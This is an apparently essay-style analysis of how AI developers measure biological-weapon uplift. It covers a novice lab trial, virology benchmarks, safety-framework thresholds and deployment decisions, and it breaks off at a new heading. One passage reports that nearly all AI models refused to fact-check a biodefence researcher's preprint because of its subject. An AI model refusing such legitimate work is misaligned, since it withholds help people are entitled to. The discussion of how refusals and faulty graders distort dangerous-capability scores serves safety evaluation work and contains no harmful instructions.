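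Torres's reading is based on the main result and is sound for the models and people in the trial. Unfiltered access to the best chatbots of mid-2025 did not enable a large share of inexperienced students to complete three basic tasks in eight weeks, so forecasts of a large jump were wrong.

Righetti is right that the nine successes are worth noticing, but five of them came without AI. Those five mainly show what a bright beginner can learn from the open internet, given a well-stocked laboratory, and they slightly weaken the premise that lack of skill is what stops attackers. The partial progress is a stronger reason for concern about AI. If chatbots get more people past the early steps, some of those people may finish when they have longer than eight weeks, or when a better model stops making the mistakes that held them back. This is a guess, because the trial ended before anyone could find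 out.

Some of the limits that Hong and colleagues list made success easier in the trial than it would be outside it. They supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. They also simplified the DNA task and kept the tasks separate, so nobody had to carry the product of one into the next. Other limits made success harder, because participants could not study at home, consult anyone or continue past August. AI might also help with obtaining equipment or planning a project, but the trial did not test either. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

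In a 2026 post for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, Righetti cautions that a trial measures the model and its user together, so it can underestimate what the model could do once people learn to use it or other developers build better tools around it. He also stresses that the trial covered only one threat model, novices doing laboratory work. Trials with trained scientists would be harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define.

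### The next trial

Trials like this are slow. According to the METR post, this one took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models came out while it was running. A company often has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti therefore proposes a trial every six months, with faster tests for each release in between. He argues that skilled staff are scarcer than money, and that adding another model costs little once the participants are in place.

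That last point holds if the new model is one more option for the same people. To find out whether it helps more than an older one, the organisers would need a separate group for each model, and hundreds of people to detect a small improvement on a 5 per cent success rate. An easier or longer set of tasks would reduce the number of people needed. If around a third of the internet group could finish, a trial with the same 153 people would be much better able to detect a doubling.

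No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have published results by early October 2026. Transformer reported in February that AI companies were said to be investing in such trials. Active Site is running a follow-up, which Hindustan Times reported in May was due later in the year. MATS's *Active Site*, a page advertising a research fellowship, offers fellows a dataset from a new 2026 study, including chat logs and notebook entries.

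After seeing the first result, the forecasters expected only 7 per cent of the AI group to finish if someone repeated the trial in 2026. Torres has since said that newer models seem less prone to inventing plausible but wrong DNA sequences. Wrong sequences were among the main obstacles in the DNA task, where the AI group lost its lead at the final step. If he is right, a repeat is most likely to show a larger effect in that task, and 7 per cent may be too low.

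## Using question sets in place of human trials

Laboratory trials like Active Site's are too slow and costly to run before every release, so developers often use question sets, or benchmarks, instead. A benchmark is a fixed list of questions or computer tasks that a model attempts alone. A program or another model usually marks the results, so no recruits or laboratory are needed.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, found that Anthropic was the only one of seven AI companies to have reported a trial with human participants. It listed OpenAI as having none, presumably because OpenAI's study had tested the much older GPT-4. At least one other company has since run a small trial, described below. Anthropic doesn't run a trial for every model, and it used only automated tests for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, because it judged that the model's capabilities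 did not go beyond those of its earlier Mythos 5.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the published tests of eight companies for the research institute Epoch AI. Closed questions with automatic marking made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological tests, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. They found no published biological tests for xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

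### What the questions ask

The question sets that companies used most often were the Virology Capabilities Test, LAB-Bench and WMDP. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, many with images, about what went wrong in experiments with viruses and how to fix it. SecureBio tried to choose problems that draw on tacit knowledge and whose answers are not online, so the test is a proxy for whether a model could give a beginner the help of an experienced colleague.

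LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests whether a model would make a useful research assistant. Its questions involve reading figures, working with DNA sequences and checking laboratory instructions. For one part, FutureHouse inserted errors into published instructions and asked models to find them. Ho and Berg object that an attacker could download the correct version.

WMDP tests hazardous knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions, including 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. Ho and Berg think many of them resemble a science quiz, perhaps because the set's makers intended it mainly for research on making models forget dangerous information. Ho and Berg consider the virology test much more informative than the other two because it comes closest to the practical problems of working with viruses.

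The virology test's marking is severe, because a test-taker has to judge all of a question's four to ten statements correctly to score. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22 per cent on questions in their own specialisms, which sounds dreadful. But suppose a question has six statements and an expert judges each one correctly 78 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole question right is

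0.78⁶ ≈ 0.23, or 23 per cent.

A model that judges 92 per cent of statements correctly would score 0.92⁶, or about 61 per cent. Real statements are not independent, so these figures are only a guide. A model may therefore be able to nearly triple the experts' score by making about a third as many mistakes. That is impressive, but it doesn't mean the model knows three times as much virology.

### Scores in 2026

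Several models now do about that well. Anthropic reports 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 56 for Mythos 5, 47 for Opus 4.8 and 45 for Sonnet 5. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which SecureBio tested in April 2026, outscored every expert who had taken the virology test. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's model, Beam, with 12 others whose weights anyone can download. The comparison also includes three newer SecureBio question sets, on dangerous human pathogens, on everyday molecular biology and on knowledge that only a few specialists have.

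| Question set | Human score or guessing rate | 13 open-weight models (Reflection AI) | GPT-5.5 (SecureBio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, all 322 questions | Experts 22% | Not tested | 52.0% |
| Virology, 107 text questions from a revised version | Experts 21% | Up to 56.4% | Not tested |
| Human pathogens | Experts 31% | 48.3% to 61% | 64.7% |
| Molecular biology | Experts 33% | 43.2% to 59.3% | 56.2% |
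| Rare specialist knowledge | Experts 14% | Up to 47.9% | 53.2% |
| WMDP chemistry | Guessing 25% | 58.6% to 78.2% | Not tested |

Beam's score of 52 per cent on the revised virology questions isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's matching score, because GPT-5.5 also had to answer the questions with images. Anthropic reports the best score from several versions of a model, including one without safeguards, whereas SecureBio averages at least ten runs. Hindustan Times gave 55 to 61 per cent for the latest models in May, without naming the models or the version of the test. Gaps of a few points between companies' reports therefore mean very little.

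The human scores should also be compared with the models' scores cautiously, because the experts usually answered only a selection of questions and none completed the full set given to the models. The WMDP chemistry results include no expert score. Beam's 62.4 per cent shows only that several other models scored higher, although Reflection AI says it shows "limited" capabilities.

### From a score to an attack

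A model with a high score on a question set makes the world more dangerous only if the score reflects real skill and a novice can get the model to use that skill. The model's advice must also lead to successful laboratory work, and a lack of laboratory skill must be what was stopping the attacker.

There is decent evidence that the scores reflect skill. Answers to the virology questions are hard to look up, and models did worse in that format than on ordinary multiple choice or written answers, according to Ho and Berg, so the format probably doesn't inflate their scores. Models also beat experts on the specialist set, which requires written answers.

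But a model that does well on short questions may still fail to finish a long project. Claude Opus 5 outscored Mythos 5 by three points on the virology test. When Anthropic gave both a 24-hour protein-design project with a budget of $10,000, Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one run and none in another, after spending hours checking its own work. Three runs are too few to settle which model is better, but they suggest that a small lead on an exam is a poor guide to which model would be more useful on longer work.

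Evidence is mixed on whether novices can get this skill out of a model. Zhang and colleagues found that AI helps novices on the virology test, but not enough for them to match the best models working alone. The test also leaves out a difficulty of real use, because its questions come with an expert's description of the problem, while a beginner may describe the wrong thing or start from a hopeless idea. Hindustan Times reported that, according to Anthropic's evaluators, the company's models often elaborated encouragingly when experts proposed something unworkable.

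A small trial by Reflection AI shows that people may achieve little with a model that scores well on question sets. It gave 20 people without a science background five hours to write a plan for recreating a known virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a model from another developer. Both models score about 60 per cent on the pathogen questions, twice the experts' score, but 17 of the 20 plans scored zero. The average was 6.6 for the Kimi K3 group and 0.4 for the Beam group, and most of that difference came from one person with Kimi K3, who scored 56, about 85 per cent of the group's total.

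The company concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion because it had no group working without AI, and because almost everyone scored zero, so the marking scheme couldn't distinguish a little help from none. Refusals may also have lowered the scores, since Beam refused about 65 per cent of high-risk biological requests in a separate test. Still, the 17 zeros are evidence against the idea that a model with twice the experts' score can turn a beginner into an expert in an afternoon.

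Active Site ran a trial that directly tested whether advice leads to successful laboratory work, and found no clear rise in the number of novices who finished. Ho and Berg accept that written tests miss hands-on skills, but think sceptics may exaggerate how much those skills matter, since expert virologists don't single them out as the main obstacle.

No question set can show that a lack of laboratory skill was the obstacle to making a biological weapon. Ho and Berg cite virology experts who say that a suitable laboratory is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed, but add that plenty of people already work in one. These people have access, but many of them also have training, so they are not the novices described in the threat model.

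People with different views of the danger want better tests. Brent and McKelvey want tests that follow the tasks a weapon-maker would have to complete. Peppin and colleagues, who are much less worried, want conditions closer to real life, and a test could easily satisfy both demands.

### Why failing tells us more than passing

Like the chatbot demonstrations of 2023, a question set is more conclusive when the model fails. Suppose 20 out of 200 models would really help an attacker, and 19 of those 20 pass a question set, as do 18 of the 180 harmless models. A pass then raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 10 per cent to 51 per cent (19 of 37), and a fail lowers it to less than 1 per cent (1 of 163).

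Now suppose that AI models in general get better at exams, and 162 of the 180 harmless models pass. Of the 181 models that pass, 19 are dangerous, or 10.5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent of all the models tested. A pass now provides almost no evidence that a model is dangerous, even though the questions have not changed.

A low score is reassuring only if the model tried to answer correctly. SecureBio reports that Claude Opus 4 refused to answer more than 90 per cent of the pathogen questions. If refusals were marked as wrong answers, as is usual, it would have scored below 10 per cent and looked far less capable than the experts. On the few questions it did answer, it outscored GPT-5.5. Those questions may have been easier, but the overall score alone would have badly misled a developer.

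Formatting errors and missing tools can also lower a model's score. Reflection AI told models to give their answers in a template containing a dollar sign. Some copied the dollar sign into the answer, and the marking program treated those answers as missing until the company fixed the problem. The company also gave models no tools for these questions, while an attacker could let a model search the web. Anyone using a low score to rule out a danger should first show that refusals, formatting and missing tools don't explain it.

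### When every model passes

All 13 open-weight models in Reflection AI's comparison beat the experts on the pathogen questions. Beam scored highest, at 61 per cent, but four others were within a point of it, which is one question on this 100-question set. A developer can no longer use the experts' score on this set to separate worrying models from the rest.

The same thing has happened to the virology test. Anthropic treats a score as notable if it reaches the experts' average of 22.1 per cent. OpenAI's o3 had already scored 43.8 per cent by June 2025, and all four Claude models listed above scored at least twice the experts' average. Ho and Berg point out that the test is not saturated in the strict sense, because models do not yet get nearly everything right and still have room to improve. The test can still show that one model knows more than another, but it can no longer rule out concern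 about any leading model.

Reflection AI responded by comparing models with one another. It judged Beam's contribution to the risk immaterial, partly because similar open models were already available. That is relevant to a single release, but if every developer measures itself against the latest competitor, scores across the field can double without any release being judged a material contribution.

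Developers can also write harder tests, but these become too easy as well. In one newer task, models use software to solve ten DNA-design problems, and 11 of the 13 models solved every problem at least once in three tries. Beam was one of them, although it succeeded in only 23 of the 28 attempts that the company counted, or 82 per cent. Counting two more attempts that ran out of time as failures would lower the figure to 77 per cent. An expert who can recognise a good design needs the model to succeed only once, but a novice who can't needs it to succeed every time, so the success rate per attempt matters more for novices.

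Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in the RAND study *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, tried to get more information from the existing questions by using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. They found many questions that couldn't show which model was better because every model answered them correctly. Some harder tasks still separated the models, and recent gains were concentrated in those tasks. The researchers describe them as "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks". The word "theorized" matters because a question can be hard merely because it is obscure.

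A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence describes how replacing tests can become a habit. A model scores in the top 1 per cent on the Biology Olympiad, critics reply that such exams reward facts anyone could have Googled, and the company asks experts for something harder. The post's complaint is fair if people had agreed beforehand that a pass would mean danger and then changed their minds, but not if they chose the test only to identify models too weak to be dangerous, since a pass should then lead to a harder test. Nobody can tell afterwards which happened unless the developer wrote down in advance what a pass would mean.

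### The case for keeping them

A large advantage of question sets over most other tests that companies publish is that outsiders can understand the results. Ho and Berg give an example of a result that is hard to interpret, from Anthropic's human trial of Claude Opus 4. The company set one level of concern at five times the internet group's performance, which was 25 per cent. That puts the level at 125 per cent, and Anthropic had not published the scoring range that might have explained that figure. With a question set, outsiders can usually read sample questions and compare models from different years and different companies, including companies that would never agree to run a joint trial.

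Ho and Berg conclude that the tests they reviewed don't provide strong evidence that language models enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still think Anthropic was largely justified in tightening its safeguards for Claude Opus 4, because the tests could not rule out the danger either. I see no contradiction there, but if the tests stay as they are, they won't be able to rule out the danger for any capable model from now on.

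SecureBio's *2025 in Review* reports that all the leading developers have cited its tests, but calls it "an open question" how scores translate into changes in real-world risk. Stephen Turner, a University of Virginia data scientist with about 15 years in and around biodefence, addresses that question in a preprint, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026). He draws on hundreds of papers to examine what the tests measure and how far that is from an estimate of risk. In September he was still looking for peer reviewers. He had also tried to have AI models check his facts, but nearly all of them refused because of the subject.

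Active Site's follow-up trial could give a first indication of whether models have become more helpful in the laboratory as their test scores have risen. The best score on the virology test was 43.8 per cent when the first trial began in June 2025, and leading models now score 52 to 59 per cent.

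## Setting the threshold

Companies decide in their safety policies, or safety frameworks, what virology score would require them to act. Until they have done so, a score of 59 per cent does not oblige them to do anything. A threshold in such a framework has three parts: a description in words of the feared capability, a test result that the company takes as a sign of it, and a safeguard that follows.

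In May 2025, for example, Anthropic was worried about a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and deploy a weapon. One sign of such a model was a score above 80 per cent on long virology tasks. The safeguard was ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a package that combined filters against misuse with security against theft of the model's weights.

Each part can fail while the other two work. The words can describe the wrong danger. Anthropic's threshold was about people with basic training, but the researchers in its five misuse cases were working scientists.

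The test can also mislead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes an automated biology test in which Opus 4.8 succeeded with seven of ten targets and the stronger Mythos Preview with none. Anthropic believes that Mythos Preview had mostly taken a reasonable approach, which the marking script wrongly penalised. Anthropic does not use this test to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but a developer that did might have concluded that its more capable model was safer.

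A safeguard can also cover the wrong route. Filters on a company's chatbot can't stop someone who steals the model and runs it on other computers. Good security makes that theft harder, but it doesn't stop a paying customer who gets past the filters.

### Anthropic's wording from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy placed a model at the third safety level if it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks. That definition specified neither an attacker nor a weapon. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company also promised to pause development if it could not put the matching safeguards in place in time.

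Until October 2024, Anthropic used one label for both a model's capabilities and its safeguards. That month it separated the two and wrote a capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In March 2025 it added a second threshold for state programmes. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* calls them CBRN-3 and CBRN-4.

CBRN-3 is the novice threshold. The attacker described in an appendix has funding and up to a year but starts without specialist expertise, and the baseline is what such a person could do with the online resources available in 2023. This is far more testable than the 2023 wording, but it is still ambiguous. The summary table refers to help to "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, while the appendix refers to help in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" one. Under the appendix's wording, a model that helped with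 a single stage could meet the threshold. Anthropic says in a footnote that it is uncertain how to choose a specific threshold and that it keeps a confidential list of the capabilities that would prompt stronger measures.

The CBRN-4 threshold covered more capable attackers. A model would cross it by enabling a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to do work approaching that of a world-class, state-backed weapons programme.

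Anthropic rewrote the whole framework in February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops radiological and nuclear weapons from the thresholds and keeps two thresholds, one for known weapons and one for novel ones. The company's system cards call them CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 keeps most of the wording of CBRN-3 but covers only weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". CB-2 replaced CBRN-4, and Anthropic revised it three months later, in version 3.3.

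| CB-2 | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | For example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| Size of help | Significant | Enough to replace a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds |
| Work covered | Making or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | The whole path from designing an agent to deploying it |
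| Consequence | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse |
| Baseline | Not stated | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |

The system card for Opus 4.8, published two days after the new wording took effect, prints the old and new texts side by side. In it, Anthropic calls the change "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold". Anthropic (2026) says in its online log of policy changes that version 3.3 "revises" the threshold to follow the threat more closely.

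"Revises" is more accurate, because each wording covers some models that the other does not. A model that enabled a team to develop a new agent about as deadly as COVID-19 could cross the new threshold but not the old one, which required something far worse. A model that halved the time an expert team needed, without replacing any of the experts, could cross only the old threshold. The second example matters more at present, because Anthropic writes in the same card that it is uncertain how much a model might speed up weapons development by people who already have the expertise. In February, a large enough acceleration could have counted as significant help, and CBRN-4 had explicitly listed acceleration.

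Anthropic also claims, more narrowly, that its reasons for finding earlier models below the old threshold would put them below the new one too. That seems right, but the reasons fit the new wording better. The company had judged Mythos Preview weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and telling promising hypotheses from poor ones. These weaknesses are good reasons to think the model could not replace a leading specialist, but weaker reasons to think it could not significantly help a team that already had one.

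The new text is at least easier to test. Nobody can say in advance what "significantly" means, but researchers could compare a team that has the model with a team that has the specialist.

The required safeguards have changed as well. In 2025 Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4, a stricter set of safeguards that it had yet to define. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic itself plans to respond to CB-2 by applying protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and by advising policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats. For the industry as a whole, it recommends much stronger safeguards that even well-funded and well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to defeat reliably.

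Anthropic says it cannot commit to that standard on its own, because if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be true, but crossing the upper biological threshold now commits the company to less than it expected in 2025.

### The other companies' thresholds

OpenAI set out its thresholds in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, and Google DeepMind in the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. Both companies specify an attacker and a kind of help, but they differ from Anthropic, and from each other, in which details they leave undefined.

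| Threshold | Actor | Agent | Size of help | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Known | Significant | Serious potential for catastrophe |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Novel | Replaces a world-leading specialist | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse |
| OpenAI, High | People with basic relevant training | Known | Meaningful, compared with the tools of 2021 | A biological or chemical threat, of no stated scale |
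| OpenAI, Critical | An expert | Novel | Enough to develop the threat | Highly dangerous |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift 1 | People with low to medium resources | Not specified | Uplift in a set of reference scenarios | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |

An AI system connected to laboratory equipment would also reach OpenAI's Critical level if it completed the whole process without human help.

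Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 describes the outcomes it wants to prevent, from the spread of known weapons among people with little skill to the development of novel ones by highly skilled people. Its most serious category requires that the model would "uniquely enable" such an outcome. That is a high bar, because a model that only matches its competitors doesn't uniquely enable anything. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, xAI set a numerical target for its safeguards, aiming to have its models answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions. A model could meet that target however dangerous its knowledge was.

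The three companies in the table mostly describe the size of the help with adjectives such as "significant" and "meaningful". OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021 and Anthropic with those of 2023, so both count help that a person could now get from another chatbot. Anthropic chose a fixed baseline year to find out how much risk the current generation of models creates. A fixed year also avoids the drift that comes from comparing each model with its latest competitors, as Reflection AI did with Beam. But experimenters can't give anyone the internet of 2023, and blocking chatbots and AI summaries, as Active Site did, only approximates it.

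### How far below the line to set the alarm

If a company tests for the dangerous capability itself, it learns of the danger only once the model has it. Companies therefore use early-warning tests, which they set to trigger at a lower level. How much lower depends on how fast models improve, how often the company tests them, how long it needs to put safeguards in place and how inaccurate the test may be:

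margin = monthly improvement × (months between tests + months to respond) + measurement error.

Suppose that scores rise by 3 points a month, that the company tests every six months and needs two more months to respond, and that the test may be wrong by 6 points. The margin is then 3 × 8 + 6 = 30 points. If the danger starts at a score of 80, the company should set the alarm at 50.

These figures are invented, but Anthropic used the same two numbers for its long virology tasks in 2025. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic treated a score below 50 per cent as ruling out the need for ASL-3 and a score above 80 per cent as showing the need for it. Scores in between called for more testing. The card gives no reason for the 30-point gap. On one of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55 per cent and Claude Opus 4, released with it, scored 83. A company that had tested only the smaller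 model would have seen a score just above the lower threshold, while its larger model was already past the upper one. The difference between the two models shows how badly an assumption of steady monthly improvement can fail.

The 2023 policy had measured its margin in effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in training methods. Anthropic meant to leave a sixfold margin below each danger level and to test again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. A model just short of the warning point would be at one-sixth of the danger level, and could reach four-sixths by the next test. That left some room, provided the company could predict how a sixfold increase in effective compute would affect a model's ability in biology.

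In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The October 2024 version dropped the figure, on the grounds that the science was too immature to support one, and called for informal forecasts of how much results would improve before the next round of testing. It also extended the time-based interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed staff to test often when they could have been improving the tests. That is a reasonable trade, but at 3 points a month, the extra three months add 9 points to the margin.

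A threshold set low enough to be safe is also crossed early and stays crossed. Ho and Berg show that AI systems mostly scored below experts on published multiple-choice biology tests in early 2023 and have since come close to perfect scores on most of them. By 2026 Anthropic was applying its CB-1 protections by default to new models at the public frontier, and a score of 80 per cent on the virology tasks had become a "benchmark of notable capability" that triggers nothing. With the protections already in place, another threshold for the same danger would have been of little use.

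Anthropic is still developing warning levels for CB-2, in stages. In one test, models analyse and design biological sequences under conditions similar to those given to 57 human specialists. The first warning level is the score that a quarter of the specialists beat, and the second is the best specialist's score. Anthropic describes success on this test as "necessary but insufficient" for designing novel sequences. Opus 4.8 passed the first level for predicting how sequences would behave but fell short of it for designing new ones.

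### How much uplift is acceptable?

So far the thresholds have been words and the alarms have been test scores. To justify a particular amount of uplift, a company would have to work out how much harm it adds. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year, without AI, of an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 deaths a year, as an average over many possible years, in nearly all of which nobody dies. If AI makes the attack 2.5 times as likely, the expected toll rises to 2,500, so AI adds 1,500 deaths a year. In general,

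added deaths = baseline chance × deaths per attack × (uplift − 1).

Turned round, the same formula gives the largest uplift that keeps the added deaths within a chosen limit:

acceptable uplift = 1 + limit ÷ (baseline chance × deaths per attack).

| Baseline chance per year | Deaths added by an uplift of 2.5 | Acceptable uplift if the limit is 1,500 deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 150 | 16 |
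| 0.1% | 1,500 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 15,000 | 1.15 |

Nobody knows which row is correct, because no one has ever carried out such an attack and so there is no frequency to count. Reasonable people could defend any of the three. Raising the measured uplift from 2.5 to 2.8 moves the middle figure from 1,500 to 1,800, while being off by one row changes it tenfold. A company could spend millions measuring uplift to the first decimal place and still not know whether the result was tolerable.

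The formula also assumes that AI multiplies the whole risk. If only a tenth of the baseline comes from the kind of attacker the trial imitates, AI adds 150 deaths in the middle row instead of 1,500. The ratio is also not very informative for people who would have had almost no chance without AI, because any real chance is then an enormous uplift.

The Claude Opus 4 system card has the clearest published figures of this kind. According to Anthropic's threat analysis, an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and an uplift of 5 or more would add significant risk. Anthropic then ran a trial in which groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet averaged 25 per cent of the marks and people with Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent, an uplift of 2.53. Every plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.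 Anthropic decided that 2.53 was too close to 2.8 to rule out the need for ASL-3.

That was a sensible reading of such a small trial. Each average had a margin of 13 points. If that figure is a standard deviation and each group had nine members, the 95 per cent range for the ratio is about 1.7 to 3.7, and 2.8 is well inside it.

The two limits are harder to assess, because the card doesn't explain how the threat analysis produced them. Anthropic says elsewhere in the chapter that its best estimates of real-world uplift rely on a probabilistic model, but it doesn't describe the model. With the invented baseline of 0.1 per cent and a million deaths, a limit of 2.8 would mean accepting 1,800 extra expected deaths a year. Anthropic may have assumed a very different baseline, and without knowing it, outsiders can't tell how much extra risk the company was prepared to accept.

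Anthropic also expressed the upper limit as a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but did not define the term. If it means a gain of 80 percentage points, nobody could reach it from a baseline of 25 per cent, nor could they reach five times the baseline, because both would require a score above 100 per cent. If it means a score of 80 per cent, that is only 3.2 times the baseline.

A plan's score is also different from the chance of an attack. Anthropic calls it conservative to apply the limits to written plans, because plans leave out hands-on skill, materials and persistence, and so are a weak guide to a real attack. That holds if a chatbot helps less in reality than on paper. But if the scores represented chances of success, the ratios for successive stages would multiply, and a ratio of 2.5 at each of three independent stages would give about 16 overall. On the other hand, every plan would have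 failed, so there may have been no uplift in working plans. The direction of the error is unknown, so applying the limits to written plans may not be conservative.

### What the experts guessed

Because there are no frequencies from which to calculate the risk, it has to be estimated by asking people. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent. The median rose to 1.5 per cent when the experts assumed that AI models matched a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. It fell back to 0.4 per cent when they also assumed compulsory screening of DNA orders and strong safeguards on companies' models.

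With 100,000 deaths as the minimum, the expected toll rises from 300 to 1,500 a year, so AI would add at least 1,200. This gives the formula an independently sourced baseline. It also suggests that safeguards could remove most of the added risk, which is a reason to trigger them early.

The estimates are still guesses about something that nobody in the survey had observed, and they cover accidents as well as attacks. The experts mostly expected models to reach the virology result after 2030, but the institute reported that a model had already done so by the spring of 2025. Either the risk had risen fivefold without anyone noticing, or the experts had overestimated how well the test indicates danger. The later survey by Parry and colleagues points to the second explanation, because even a fivefold gain in laboratory work raised its median estimate only to 0.7 per cent. The panels and questions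 differed, but it is odd that a good test result would worry experts more than a large gain in laboratory work.

Anthropic's own staff also disagree about how large the risk is and whether anyone can meaningfully estimate it. The company calls both questions "a source of healthy debate" in a footnote to *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025).

### Numbers or judgement

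If the numbers rest on guesses, a company might do better to drop them and weigh all the evidence when it assesses a model. Anthropic has moved a long way towards this approach. Since October 2024, its policy has not tied thresholds to tests chosen in advance. The company argued then that such tests may miss new dangers or signal danger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

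The company has since gained a better argument from experience. Explaining the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said that fixed capability levels had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected, and gave biology as the example. Quick tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but they did not show that it was high, and slower trials had also been inconclusive. A numerical threshold would not have resolved this, because the doubt was about what the test results meant.

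The argument for numerical thresholds is that a company judges its own model and may be tempted to fit the threshold to the result, especially when the model is finished and has a launch date. In a forum thread on the 2024 version, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one commenter objected that the decision fell to a chief executive who is "hugely incentivized to decide to deploy". Another replied that the old policy had never fully specified its tests either, and that the chief executive only approves or rejects a written case that the model is below the threshold.

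The reply is correct about the old policy, but it doesn't answer the objection, because whoever approves the case still decides whether it is good enough. Outsiders can also criticise the limits of 2.8 and 5 and hold Anthropic to them because it published them, which they can't do with a word like "significantly".

A numerical threshold can set the burden of proof without deciding the outcome by itself. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was well below a threshold, and if it could not, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. An imprecise threshold does limited harm under such a rule, because a result close to it leads to stronger safeguards. The drawback is that legitimate researchers run into filters that may prove unnecessary. A company could also allow itself to override its threshold only if it gives its reasons in writing before release.

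Version 3.4 relies mainly on published argument. Anthropic commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months that discusses whether it believes its models have crossed each threshold. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and also omits information that matters for judging the risk. Crossing CB-1 or CB-2 does not trigger a review, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can ask for one.

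## Deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold

Even when a threshold is carefully worded, someone has to judge whether a new model has crossed it. The table lists the main decisions Anthropic and OpenAI have made since May 2025. The lower threshold is Anthropic's CBRN-3 (later CB-1) or OpenAI's High, and the upper threshold is Anthropic's CBRN-4 (later CB-2) or OpenAI's Critical.

| Date | Model | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
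|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule it out | Not crossed |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as crossed | Not crossed |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Probably crossed | Not crossed |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Crossed | Not crossed |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 (three models) | Treated as crossed | Not crossed |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Crossed | Not crossed, "with some uncertainty" |
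| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Crossed | Not crossed |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Crossed | Not crossed |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | Crossed | Not crossed |

Neither company has shown that a novice could make a weapon with any of these models, but both strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule it out.

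### Safeguards without proof

Anthropic had ten kinds of evidence about Claude Opus 4's biological capabilities, including knowledge questions, expert red-team exercises and a trial with human participants. It concluded that it could not rule out the model giving dangerous help to people with basic training, and released the model under its ASL-3 safeguards.

OpenAI took a similar step two months later. In June 2025 it still placed o3, one of its most advanced reasoning models, below High, according to the technology site BGR, although o3 had scored about twice as well as expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. In July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could also use a computer's command line, and treated it as High. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called its decision precautionary.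 It gave the same reason for treating gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5, as High.

Google DeepMind reported in its August 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think that the model had reached the early-warning level for the company's first CBRN threshold, but not the threshold itself.

A precautionary decision is hard to reverse, because a company that has treated one model as having crossed the threshold needs a good reason to treat a stronger successor differently. Continued uncertainty is not enough. By July 2026, OpenAI was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High.

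### What a trial of about eighteen people can settle

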